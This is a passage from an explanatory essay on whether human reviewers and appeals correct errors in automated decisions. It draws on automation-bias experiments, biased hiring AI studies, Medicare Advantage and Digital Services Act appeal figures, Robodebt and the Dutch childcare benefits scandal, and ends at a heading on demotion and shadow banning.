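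Psychologists began studying the problem in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes work from 1999 by Skitka and colleagues, in which people with a computer aid in the cockpit cross-checked less and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

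But people don't always defer to machines more than to other advisers. In a 2023 paper, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave 605 people in the Netherlands a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

In a second experiment, with 904 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This selective acceptance can create discrimination even when the model has none. For example, if a model wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and reviewers catch half of the mistakes in one group and a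 fifth in the other, 50 wrong refusals remain in the first and 80 in the second.

The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, run with 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness helps, but the experiment did not measure how long the effect lasts.

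Reviewers may also let errors stand because correcting them takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI corrected fewer of them. In a bank, confirming a refusal may take one click, while reversing it may require a written justification and a manager's signature.

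A loan officer also has a personal incentive to confirm the model's refusals. If she approves an applicant the model refused and he defaults, the bank can trace the loss to her decision, but if she confirms a wrong refusal, nobody finds out, because the applicant never gets the chance to repay. The incentive is to refuse rather than to agree with the model, but when she is reviewing a refusal, both lead to the same decision.

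Time pressure makes all of this worse. An officer could realistically have only four minutes for each file. When a defendant doesn't answer a lawsuit, American court staff check whether the other side has met the requirements for winning by default. They typically spend about four minutes on a case, according to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Inexperienced participants in the paper's simulation had up to ten minutes.

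Reviewers may also look less carefully when the system is accurate. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international skills survey, so he knew every candidate's real ability. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had a tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and they were told which.

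Without AI, recruiters spent about 20 seconds on an application. Those with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer, while those with the 85% tool spent no more time than those without AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that people with better AI "fall asleep", and that a worse tool can produce better decisions.

The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. The two groups made about the same share of correct decisions, 75.4% with the weaker tool and 74.4% with the stronger one. The weaker tool's advantage appeared only on a score that also took the recruiters' confidence into account, and its statistical significance was borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions also described the tools differently, such as "very well" versus "well", so it is hard to know what the recruiters were reacting to. The evidence for the difference in time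 is much stronger.

Over time, reviewers may lose the ability to catch the system's errors. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that pathologists who nominally supervise an AI could become steadily less able to catch its mistakes, and that hospitals must maintain the pathologists' expertise even if the AI can handle the volume. Few studies have measured this directly. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes in the same months may explain the drop.

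### Biased recommendations and fluent reasons

Laws often require human review to protect against discrimination, so it matters whether reviewers notice a biased system. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 online participants in the United States, who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so choosing three nearly always meant favouring one group.

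In a study by Wilson and colleagues, participants considering candidates for high-status jobs without AI advice favoured White candidates 49% of the time. They did so 90% of the time when the AI recommended only White candidates, and 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. The researchers also simulated a milder bias, modelled on how real language models had ranked similar résumés. That AI favoured White candidates in about 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%.

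Scepticism about the AI's advice gave participants limited protection against its influence. For high-status jobs, participants who rated the advice poor still moved strongly towards non-White candidates when the AI recommended only them. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task increased selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype by 13%, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

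The participants were not professional recruiters, and the résumés were equally strong, which made it easy to go along with the AI. A reviewer who saw that the AI had passed over a better candidate might well object. But the design shows how bias can survive review. When candidates are close, each recommendation looks reasonable by itself, and the bias is visible only across many decisions, which the reviewer never sees together.

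One remedy is to show reviewers the system's overall bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), non-experts decided mock parole cases with an AI recommending whether to grant or deny parole. For some decisions they also saw a chart of the AI's bias across all cases, and these explanations made their decisions fairer. This was a laboratory study, and the remedy requires someone to have measured the bias first.

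Language models raise a newer problem because they can supply a fluent explanation with every recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research, which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, and that they reduce over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) fits that account and is more encouraging. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5% right, compared with 55.5% for those given explanations by human experts and 72.5% for those who saw the prediction with reasons written by a language model. When the AI's prediction was wrong, participants still answered correctly 47.5% of the time with the model's reasons and 27.5% without them, so the reasons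 did not simply make them more compliant.

Even so, reviewers missed more than half of the wrong predictions, and LSAT questions are unusually favourable because everything needed to check the reasoning is printed in the question. A loan officer who reads that the cook's "employment history suggests instability" can't check the claim from the page, and may not realise that it only restates the four points for each year with one employer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that an interface can make unsupported reasons look authoritative and lead reviewers to put their effort into confirming them. Fluent reasons therefore probably help when they lead reviewers to evidence, but may do harm if reviewers accept them without it.

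### False reassurance

Some critics conclude from this that laws should stop relying on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 40 policies that prescribe such oversight. He found that they assume people can provide oversight that the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms, because an agency that puts an official at the end of the process can say it has dealt with the risk. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and Kak, 2021) notes the irony that governments ask people to oversee algorithms introduced to make up for human deficiencies.

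*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector rules, partly because it is politically reassuring. It may also reassure applicants. The job seekers whom Wang and colleagues surveyed strongly preferred hiring systems in which a human made the decision, though nobody had told them whether the human caught any mistakes. Human involvement can therefore make a system seem more legitimate without improving its decisions.

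The reviewer may also get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer with four minutes per case, a file containing a false entry and a manager who expects 120 decisions a day has little control over the cook's refusal. But her name is on the decision, while the vendor who chose the weights and the manager who set the pace are harder to identify.

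Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would review both before the agency went ahead. This answers the objection about false reassurance well, because an agency could no longer cite untested oversight. It does less for a person whose file is wrong. Even when the public has carefully approved a system, someone still has to look at the cook's evidence about the previous tenant. Green's argument is therefore strongest against using human review to justify a system, and much weaker against having reviewers.

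### Conditions under which review works

Other researchers conclude that review needs better design. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sorts remedies for over-reliance into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that teach them how reliable the system is.

The best-known remedy of the former kind is an independent first judgement, in which the reviewer records her decision before she sees the machine's. When Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar devices in 2021, participants relied less on wrong advice than they did with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An employer who surveys its staff about a new tool could therefore easily drop the part that works. The method also saves a bank very little, because an officer must judge each file from scratch. The bank could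 limit it to a random tenth of refusals, which would still show how often its officers and its model disagree.

Reviewers also need time, authority and information. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* argues that a human in the loop is weak evidence of oversight unless the reviewer has all three. For the cook, information matters most. An officer can find the error by phoning her or asking the credit agency who lived at the address, but not by spending an hour on the file the system used. The case for giving reviewers outside evidence rests more on this reasoning than on experiments, which usually give reviewers and the machine the same facts.

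A bank that logs each time an officer overrides the model can check whether she ever disagrees with it and, later, whether the people she approved repaid. But logging can also discourage disagreement. If officers have to write a reason only when they override the model, overriding takes more effort than agreeing, and the experiment with 2,784 participants suggests that they will do it less. Requiring a short reason for agreeing as well would remove that difference.

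A log doesn't show which wrong outputs the officer let through. To estimate how often this happens, the bank could insert refusals it knows to be wrong and count how many the officer catches. Airports already test security staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into the stream of X-rays.

### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

All these remedies aim to make people go against the machine when it is wrong, but they can also make people go against it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

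The average combines gains and losses. People working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

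The overall pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI and pool the results, which came from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and trailed the better of the two by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the earlier analysis found that they made no significant difference. That finding is exploratory, and studies that offer explanations may differ in other ways.

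Collins would remove people from simple predictions like those in Dell'Acqua's experiment. The stronger tool was right 85% of the time by itself, and recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time, so the firm would have done better without them. The recruiters whose tool was practically always right knew its record and still scored only about 85%, which also supports his view.

That conclusion is sound for a task like Dell'Acqua's, which has one criterion and a known right answer, but many decisions are not like that. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang and others, 2025) used a randomised trial in a real court to compare a judge alone, a judge with a risk score, and algorithms alone. The score did not improve decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with an algorithm would have made them worse. A bank can't easily make such a comparison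 for the people it turned down.

A less accurate reviewer can also improve a more accurate model if she overrules it only when she has information that it lacks. Suppose the model is right about 85 applicants in 100 and the reviewer alone would be right about 72. If she overrules the model whenever she disagrees, she will probably lower the number of correct decisions. But if five of the model's 15 mistakes come from false entries that she can check by telephone, and she changes only those decisions, the total rises to 90.

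The bank can judge her other overrides by its own break-even point, which is four borrowers in five repaying. If she approves 100 people whom the model refused, more than 80 must repay for the bank to come out ahead. If fewer than 80 repay, the bank has a fair reason to narrow her discretion, at least if it accepts the model's aim. The bank can't use an accuracy score to decide whether years in the trade should count.

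People may therefore be more useful in roles other than checking every output. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI had divided the work, though this finding was also exploratory. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes people as in the loop when they approve each decision, on the loop when they step in for exceptions, and over the loop when they set a system's objectives and review its overall results. Reviewers over the loop are best placed to notice that an AI favours White candidates or gives seasonal workers low scores, but they won't find the cook's false entry unless she complains.

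## Who appeals, and does a successful appeal change the system?

Few people challenge a refusal, even when they have a right to. Suppose the cook's bank wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants in a year. A tenth of them appeal, and reviewers reverse four fifths of the refusals they look at again:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 80

The bank corrects 80 of its 1,000 mistaken refusals, and the other 920 stand. It can truthfully advertise that 80% of appeals succeed, even though it corrected only 8% of its mistakes.

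In practice nobody knows the figure of 1,000. The bank knows only how many people it refused, how many appealed and how many won. To judge the other refusals from these numbers, it would have to assume that people who appeal have similar cases to people who don't. But people may appeal mainly when they have good evidence, in which case most of the other refusals were probably right. Or they may appeal mainly when they have time and a friend who knows the law, in which case the other refusals could be wrong just as often. A successful appeal doesn't always mean the bank made a mistake either, since the applicant may have left out a payslip the first time.

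### Refusals of care in Medicare Advantage

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that cover more than half of the older and disabled Americans in the public Medicare scheme. The insurers require prior authorisation for expensive care, meaning approval before the patient receives it. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

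That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so the insurers changed roughly 9% of their refusals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. If all of those were right, the insurers made at most 380,000 mistakes that an appeal could correct. If reviewers would have reversed them at the same rate as the appealed ones, the total is about 3.3 million. The published data are consistent with both figures and anything in between. KFF notes that some reversals may only mean that the first request lacked a document, though the patient may still have waited longer for care.

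Newer figures don't allow this calculation, because insurers have to publish percentages but not the number of appeals. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appealed refusals may have rejected every appeal or received none. Insurers have had to publish some of their own results since 2026, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them for 2025. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed. These figures cover fewer insurers than the earlier ones and leave out urgent requests, so they don't show that reversals have become rarer.

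The federal data also don't record whether software took part in a refusal. The closest thing to a test concerns one contractor, naviHealth, which belongs to UnitedHealth Group. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined June 2024 requests to enter skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term care after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers under review refused 12% of the requests. Patients appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of the appeals. NaviHealth handled half of all the requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves. Appeals against naviHealth's refusals succeeded 97% of the time.

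NaviHealth is also known for nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A class action filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care and that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. The inspector general's figures don't show whether the software caused the refusals, because they compare contractors rather than tools and cover admissions, while the lawsuit is mostly about when care ended. The lawsuit's 90% is also weak evidence, because it is the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

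Two sets of findings from the inspector general's office together show that a reversal rate gives little information by itself. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives the share of requests that insurers refused for three kinds of care. ASHE, a society for engineers in American hospitals, reports how often insurers reversed their refusals on appeal.

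| Care after a hospital stay | Requests refused | Appealed refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 95% |

Insurers were least likely to reverse their refusals on appeal for the kinds of care they refused most often. They may have had better reasons for refusing the two more expensive kinds, or they may be less willing to reverse a refusal when more money is at stake. The table fits both explanations because the insurer that refused the request also decides the appeal.

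In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer stands by its refusal after an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Two other American schemes have no automatic outside review. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% of appealed refusals in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplace. The inspector general suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers more careful with appeals. That is plausible, and it would mean that an outside reviewer affects many cases it never sees. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule covers long-term care hospitals.

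### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a fuller set of rights than most loan applicants have. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post, suspends an account or makes a post less visible must tell the user why. The notice must include the facts, the law or house rule the platform relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires platforms to offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after the decision, and they may not decide complaints by software alone. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also use this system.

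Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent and competent. The platform must deal with that body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow its decision. The user can still go to court. The smallest companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. According to InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), a Greek report on the same release, platforms recorded more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. If that pace held for the full two years, users appealed fewer than one decision in 200, though many of the others probably concerned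 spam that nobody would defend.

The European Commission found provisionally in 2025 that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or send evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta, which owns both, must add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made this commitment binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to comply. Until then, even a successful appeal on Facebook is only a second review of the post, with no chance for the user to argue.

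Far fewer disputes go to a body outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes received in the year to March 2026, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit, and more than 10,200 decisions. In 2,907 of those decisions the Centre saw the disputed post or other material, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of those 2,907 cases. The rate was 63% when the platform had left up a reported post, 52% when it had removed a post, and 35% in the few account suspensions the Centre could examine.

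In the other 7,378 cases the platform sent nothing to review, and the Centre found for the user by default. Counting those as wins would give users a success rate of 88%, but nobody had reviewed whether the platform was right in those cases. Most of the defaults concerned account suspensions. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the material in fewer than 100 of them. A user may therefore win after a couple of months without getting the account back.

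Appeals Centre Europe does not consistently learn whether platforms carry out its decisions. It does know what happened to more than 1,000 disputes from three civil society groups, mostly about hate speech that platforms had left up. It sided with the groups in 68% of these disputes, but knows of only a handful that the platforms acted on.

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives better data from another dispute body, User Rights in Berlin. TikTok handled the content in line with the body's decision in almost 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases involving TikTok, 53% involving LinkedIn and under 7% involving Meta. Some of the writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have a stake in the system's growth. But the way User Rights counts probably doesn't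 explain such a large difference between platforms, since the cases all went through the same body's procedures.

The Commission has not yet said whether this breaks the law. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study the Commission published in November 2026, concludes that the system works and is developing, but that its effectiveness depends on clearer law, more consistent procedures and cooperation in good faith. It identifies five problem areas, including how case information is exchanged, the fees and how decisions are carried out. It deliberately does not judge whether the largest platforms comply. In December the Commission opened a wider evaluation of the Act. It aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

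### Whether the fees reward quantity

The outside bodies charge users nothing, and the platform pays for each case whoever wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this rewards bodies for handling many cases instead of handling them well. They start from a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that influenced the law. In a game that simulated content moderation, outside dispute settlement made platforms' decisions more accurate. But in the game the complainant paid a noticeable fee, refunded only if they won, the platform paid the dispute body only when it lost, and the decision was binding.

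The Commission's first draft used the same fee model. The final Act made decisions non-binding, partly for fear of privatising the courts, and made the user's fee optional. Users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges them loses business to those that don't. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 fee but never charged it, Italy's body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary's regulator cut its body's fee to zero in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with an industry partnership of the platforms that pay the bodies' fees, ask for empirical research before the flaw becomes fatal.

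Their account of the incentive is convincing, but it is less clear how much harm the incentive does. Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) notes that a body may not charge platforms more than its costs, although the Act doesn't define those costs. Appeals Centre Europe also sided with platforms in 41% of the cases it could examine, which would be surprising if it were simply trying to please its users.

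Restoring the user's fee would also bring little benefit unless decisions became binding. A group that submitted 1,000 disputes at €5 each and won 680 would pay €5,000 and get €3,400 back, but nearly all the disputed posts might stay online. A €5 fee could discourage weak complaints, but it would discourage people who have lost faith in the platform at least as much.

### People who do not appeal

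Some people don't know that they can appeal. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, recalls that Appeals Centre Europe, which he runs, received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024, when most people in the EU had never heard of outside appeals bodies. By May 2026 it could receive 128 in a day. Platforms are supposed to tell users that they can appeal to these bodies, but the Centre complains that they do this badly.

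Others know they can appeal but not what to say. Germany's regulator received 2,033 complaints about possible breaches of the Act in 2025, according to heise online's *DSA Report*, and people mainly criticised the reasons platforms gave for suspensions and the lack of openness about removals. Appeals can also take too long to help. A patient who needs a place in a nursing facility this week may pay for it or go home rather than wait. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, by which time a removed post about a demonstration is of little use.

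The Harvard researchers interviewed applicants for public services, who also feared the consequences of complaining. A survey of people who did appeal would miss them.

Better letters would help only some of these people. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita Semperena, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who rent out their homes. They conclude that explanations should be tailored to the person and that contesting a decision is cooperative work. People with a home to rent out are unlikely to be those with the least money or confidence, so others probably need even more help with a challenge.

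When only some people have help appealing, errors are corrected unevenly, even if reviewers treat everyone the same. Suppose that 500 of the bank's 1,000 wrongly refused applicants know someone who can help and 500 don't. If 18% of the first group and 2% of the second appeal, there are 90 and 10 appeals. Reviewers who reverse 80% of the refusals in each group correct 72 and 8, leaving 428 wrong refusals in the first group and 492 in the second.

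Organisations that appeal on behalf of other people can make up some of this difference. The three civil society groups brought more than a third of the cases in which Appeals Centre Europe examined the material. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its cases. Most concerned hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had never assessed, a weakness that no single user could have demonstrated.

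Experienced complainants also do better when they first report content. *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* (INACH) found that platforms removed over 85% of illegal content reported through special channels for expert organisations. When digiQ reported content as an ordinary user, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess a report, while TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up. But expertise isn't always enough. Platforms removed only about half of the illegal content reported by HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, even though it pursued internal complaints and, in many cases, outside proceedings.

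### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which kept running while people won appeals against it, calculated debts by averaging income. The tax office had records of people's yearly earnings, but welfare payments depended on their fortnightly earnings, so the software divided the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, a seasonal worker might earn A$26,000 between July and December and properly claim benefits from January to June, when she earns nothing. Averaging would credit her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she claimed. The government would then demand repayment unless she could find old payslips showing when she had earned the money.

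In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, held in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. His reasoning applied to every notice that relied on averaging alone, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and was not bound by them in later cases. The government did not use its right to appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public, and it went on sending notices.

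When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, which left the judge nothing to decide. An organisation that can settle any case it expects to lose can keep a bad rule in place for a long time. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a case for Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. Lawyers filed a class action the same month, and in May 2020 the government promised refunds.

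The judge who approved the class action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government paid A$112 million on top of the refunds and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. In 2023, a royal commission recommended that the welfare agencies set up a system to identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal questions and refer those decisions to their senior lawyers. This reform is inexpensive, and had it existed in 2017, officials would at least have found it harder to say that they did not know.

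### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents went to court over demands to repay childcare allowances and lost. The allowance covered part of the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay the rest. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire allowance for the year, and families lost their homes over such demands. A mother who had received €10,000 and owed €2,000 herself might have to repay all €10,000 if she could document only €1,900.

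Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, read the law as leaving the authority no choice but to demand full repayment. It then held that the authority had to consider whether full repayment was proportionate. Both the Council and the district courts later admitted that they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

The officials were applying a harsh rule as the courts then understood it, so the courts upheld each harsh decision that was appealed. A low success rate on appeal would have looked like proof that the authority's decisions were sound.

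A software risk model caused a separate injustice. It chose which applications officials would check by hand, and it treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Neither the officials nor the parents learned why the model had picked a file. A parent in court was arguing about receipts, so the judge had no occasion to ask why the authority had investigated that parent and not a neighbour.

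The pattern came to light because one lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented many parents who used her husband's childminding agency and noticed that the authority had stopped their allowances at the same time. The national ombudsman took up the cases of 232 families in 2017 and called the treatment disproportionately harsh. Journalists and members of parliament pursued the matter, a parliamentary inquiry condemned both the courts and the government in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Many of the children had grown up by the time the families received payments and apologies.

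### From single corrections to a different rule

A company may have financial reasons to correct its decisions for people who complain but leave its rule alone. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 hospital stays that cost $10,000 each. With the same rates of appeal and reversal as at the bank, it pays $800,000 for 80 stays and perhaps $50,000 to process 100 appeals. It saves $9.2 million on the other 920 stays. This can happen without anyone intending it if the appeals department and the people who set the rule report to different managers, and neither loses money when the same mistake recurs.

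A group claim can cover people who never complained. As Robodebt showed, a class action can recover much more than single appeals. EU law now lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people over breaches of the Digital Services Act or the GDPR. But these cases need funding and take years, and a company may settle for an amount it finds acceptable, which can leave the legal question open.

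Worker representatives can act earlier, while the system is still running. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate at least every two years, together with workers' representatives, how their automated systems' decisions affect workers. If the evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent further infringements, which can include changing the system or switching it off. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay for an expert to help the representatives. This is one of the few legal duties that connect a wrong decision to the design of the system. It depends on workers having representatives, and many delivery riders have none. Borrowers and welfare claimants rarely have anything comparable.

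Auditors don't have to wait for anyone to complain. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes an auditor rating the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of children for the second year running, after the company again refused to verify ages across its whole site. An audit can expose a policy that no appeal about one account would reach, but it takes a regulator to make the company change it. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, which is a reason for caution about favourable reports.

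A duty to learn from reversals would make the organisation use evidence it already has. The Digital Services Act partly creates such a duty by listing carrying out the decisions of outside bodies among the measures very large platforms can take to reduce the risks they create for society. Appeals Centre Europe has given the Commission examples from its hate speech cases for that purpose. In the United States, HHS OIG recommended that the agency that runs Medicare address the causes of the many wrong refusals of nursing care. It also recommended finding out why insurers refused 40% of such requests from people already living in nursing homes and 11% from everyone else. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the advice, but it is testing more detailed data collection and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027.

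Even a conscientious organisation would learn only from the people who appealed. It could fill the gap by reviewing a random sample of uncontested refusals as carefully as it reviews appeals. If the bank re-examined 200 and found 30 of them wrong, it could estimate that 15% of all its uncontested refusals were wrong, give or take about five percentage points. Reviewers would have to contact the applicants as well as reread their files. The bank would have to do 200 careful reviews a year, but the sample would include people who were too frightened or too busy to complain.

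Re-examining cases by the organisation's own standard would still have missed the Dutch injustice. In 2015, a careful reviewer with a random sample of parents' files would have checked the receipts, applied the rule as the Council of State read it, and found that the authority had mostly decided correctly. To expose the injustice, the reviewer would have needed permission to report that the rule itself was wrong, and someone with the power to change it would have needed to read the report.

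## Can a ranking or a recommendation be contested?

A reviewer can reverse a loan refusal, a post removal or a debt notice, but a place in a ranking has no opposite to order because it depends on where everyone else stands. Suppose the hotel cook is one of 200 applicants for a head chef's job. The employer's software scores the applications, and a manager interviews the ten highest scorers. The software fails to read the cook's hygiene certificate and ranks her 14th. With the certificate she would have come eighth, so she complains and the employer corrects her score. The man who was tenth is now 11th and loses his interview, although his file contains no mistake and nobody asked for his side of the dispute.

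His claim is weaker than hers, since he owed his place to an error about someone else. But if the software also missed the certificate of the woman in 12th place, correcting only the cook's score moves her down to 13th. An employer that corrects one score in a ranking can push down people who suffered the same error and did not contest it, whereas a bank can correct one loan file without changing the outcome for other applicants.

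The employer could interview 11 people instead, which is probably the best remedy here. There is still only one job, so if all the candidates have an equal chance, each one's falls from 10% to about 9%. The cook may also rank too low because somebody else ranks too high, for example by exaggerating his experience. Her own file would then be correct, and an appeal based on it would not reveal the problem.

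Often a ranking has no correct order that an appeal could restore. Suppose a hotel is comparing two job applicants. Ana scores 9 for experience and 5 for languages, and Ben scores 6 and 8. Ana wins by 7.4 to 6.8 if experience counts for 60% of the total, but Ben wins by 7.2 to 6.6 if it counts for 40%. The hotel could defend either weighting. A loan model predicts something that will turn out true or false, but no later event shows that a post belonged third in a feed. A platform can check whether people watched what it predicted they would, but that doesn't answer a musician who objects that popularity is the wrong test.

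Feeds are harder to contest than shortlists because each viewer sees a different order and the order keeps changing. Even researchers struggle to establish how a feed behaves. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that rerunning earlier tests of TikTok's feed after three years gave markedly different results, and that small changes in how the test accounts behaved could alter the findings. The musician can't look up her position, and she gets no letter like the one a bank sends to people it rejects. She sees only that fewer people are playing her songs.

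Being ranked low is also not a wrong in itself. *Every Relevant Detail*, a review of Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy's book *The Ordinal Society*, gives the example of dating apps, where some people attract more interest than others and it would be odd to claim a right to be equally desired. Anyone who contests a ranking needs some other ground, and the possible grounds depend on who is complaining. The musician wants people to find her songs. A listener wants a feed that suits him, and has no duty to hear her. The public has an interest in what millions of people see, even when every musician and every listener is satisfied.

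### Demotion and shadow banning

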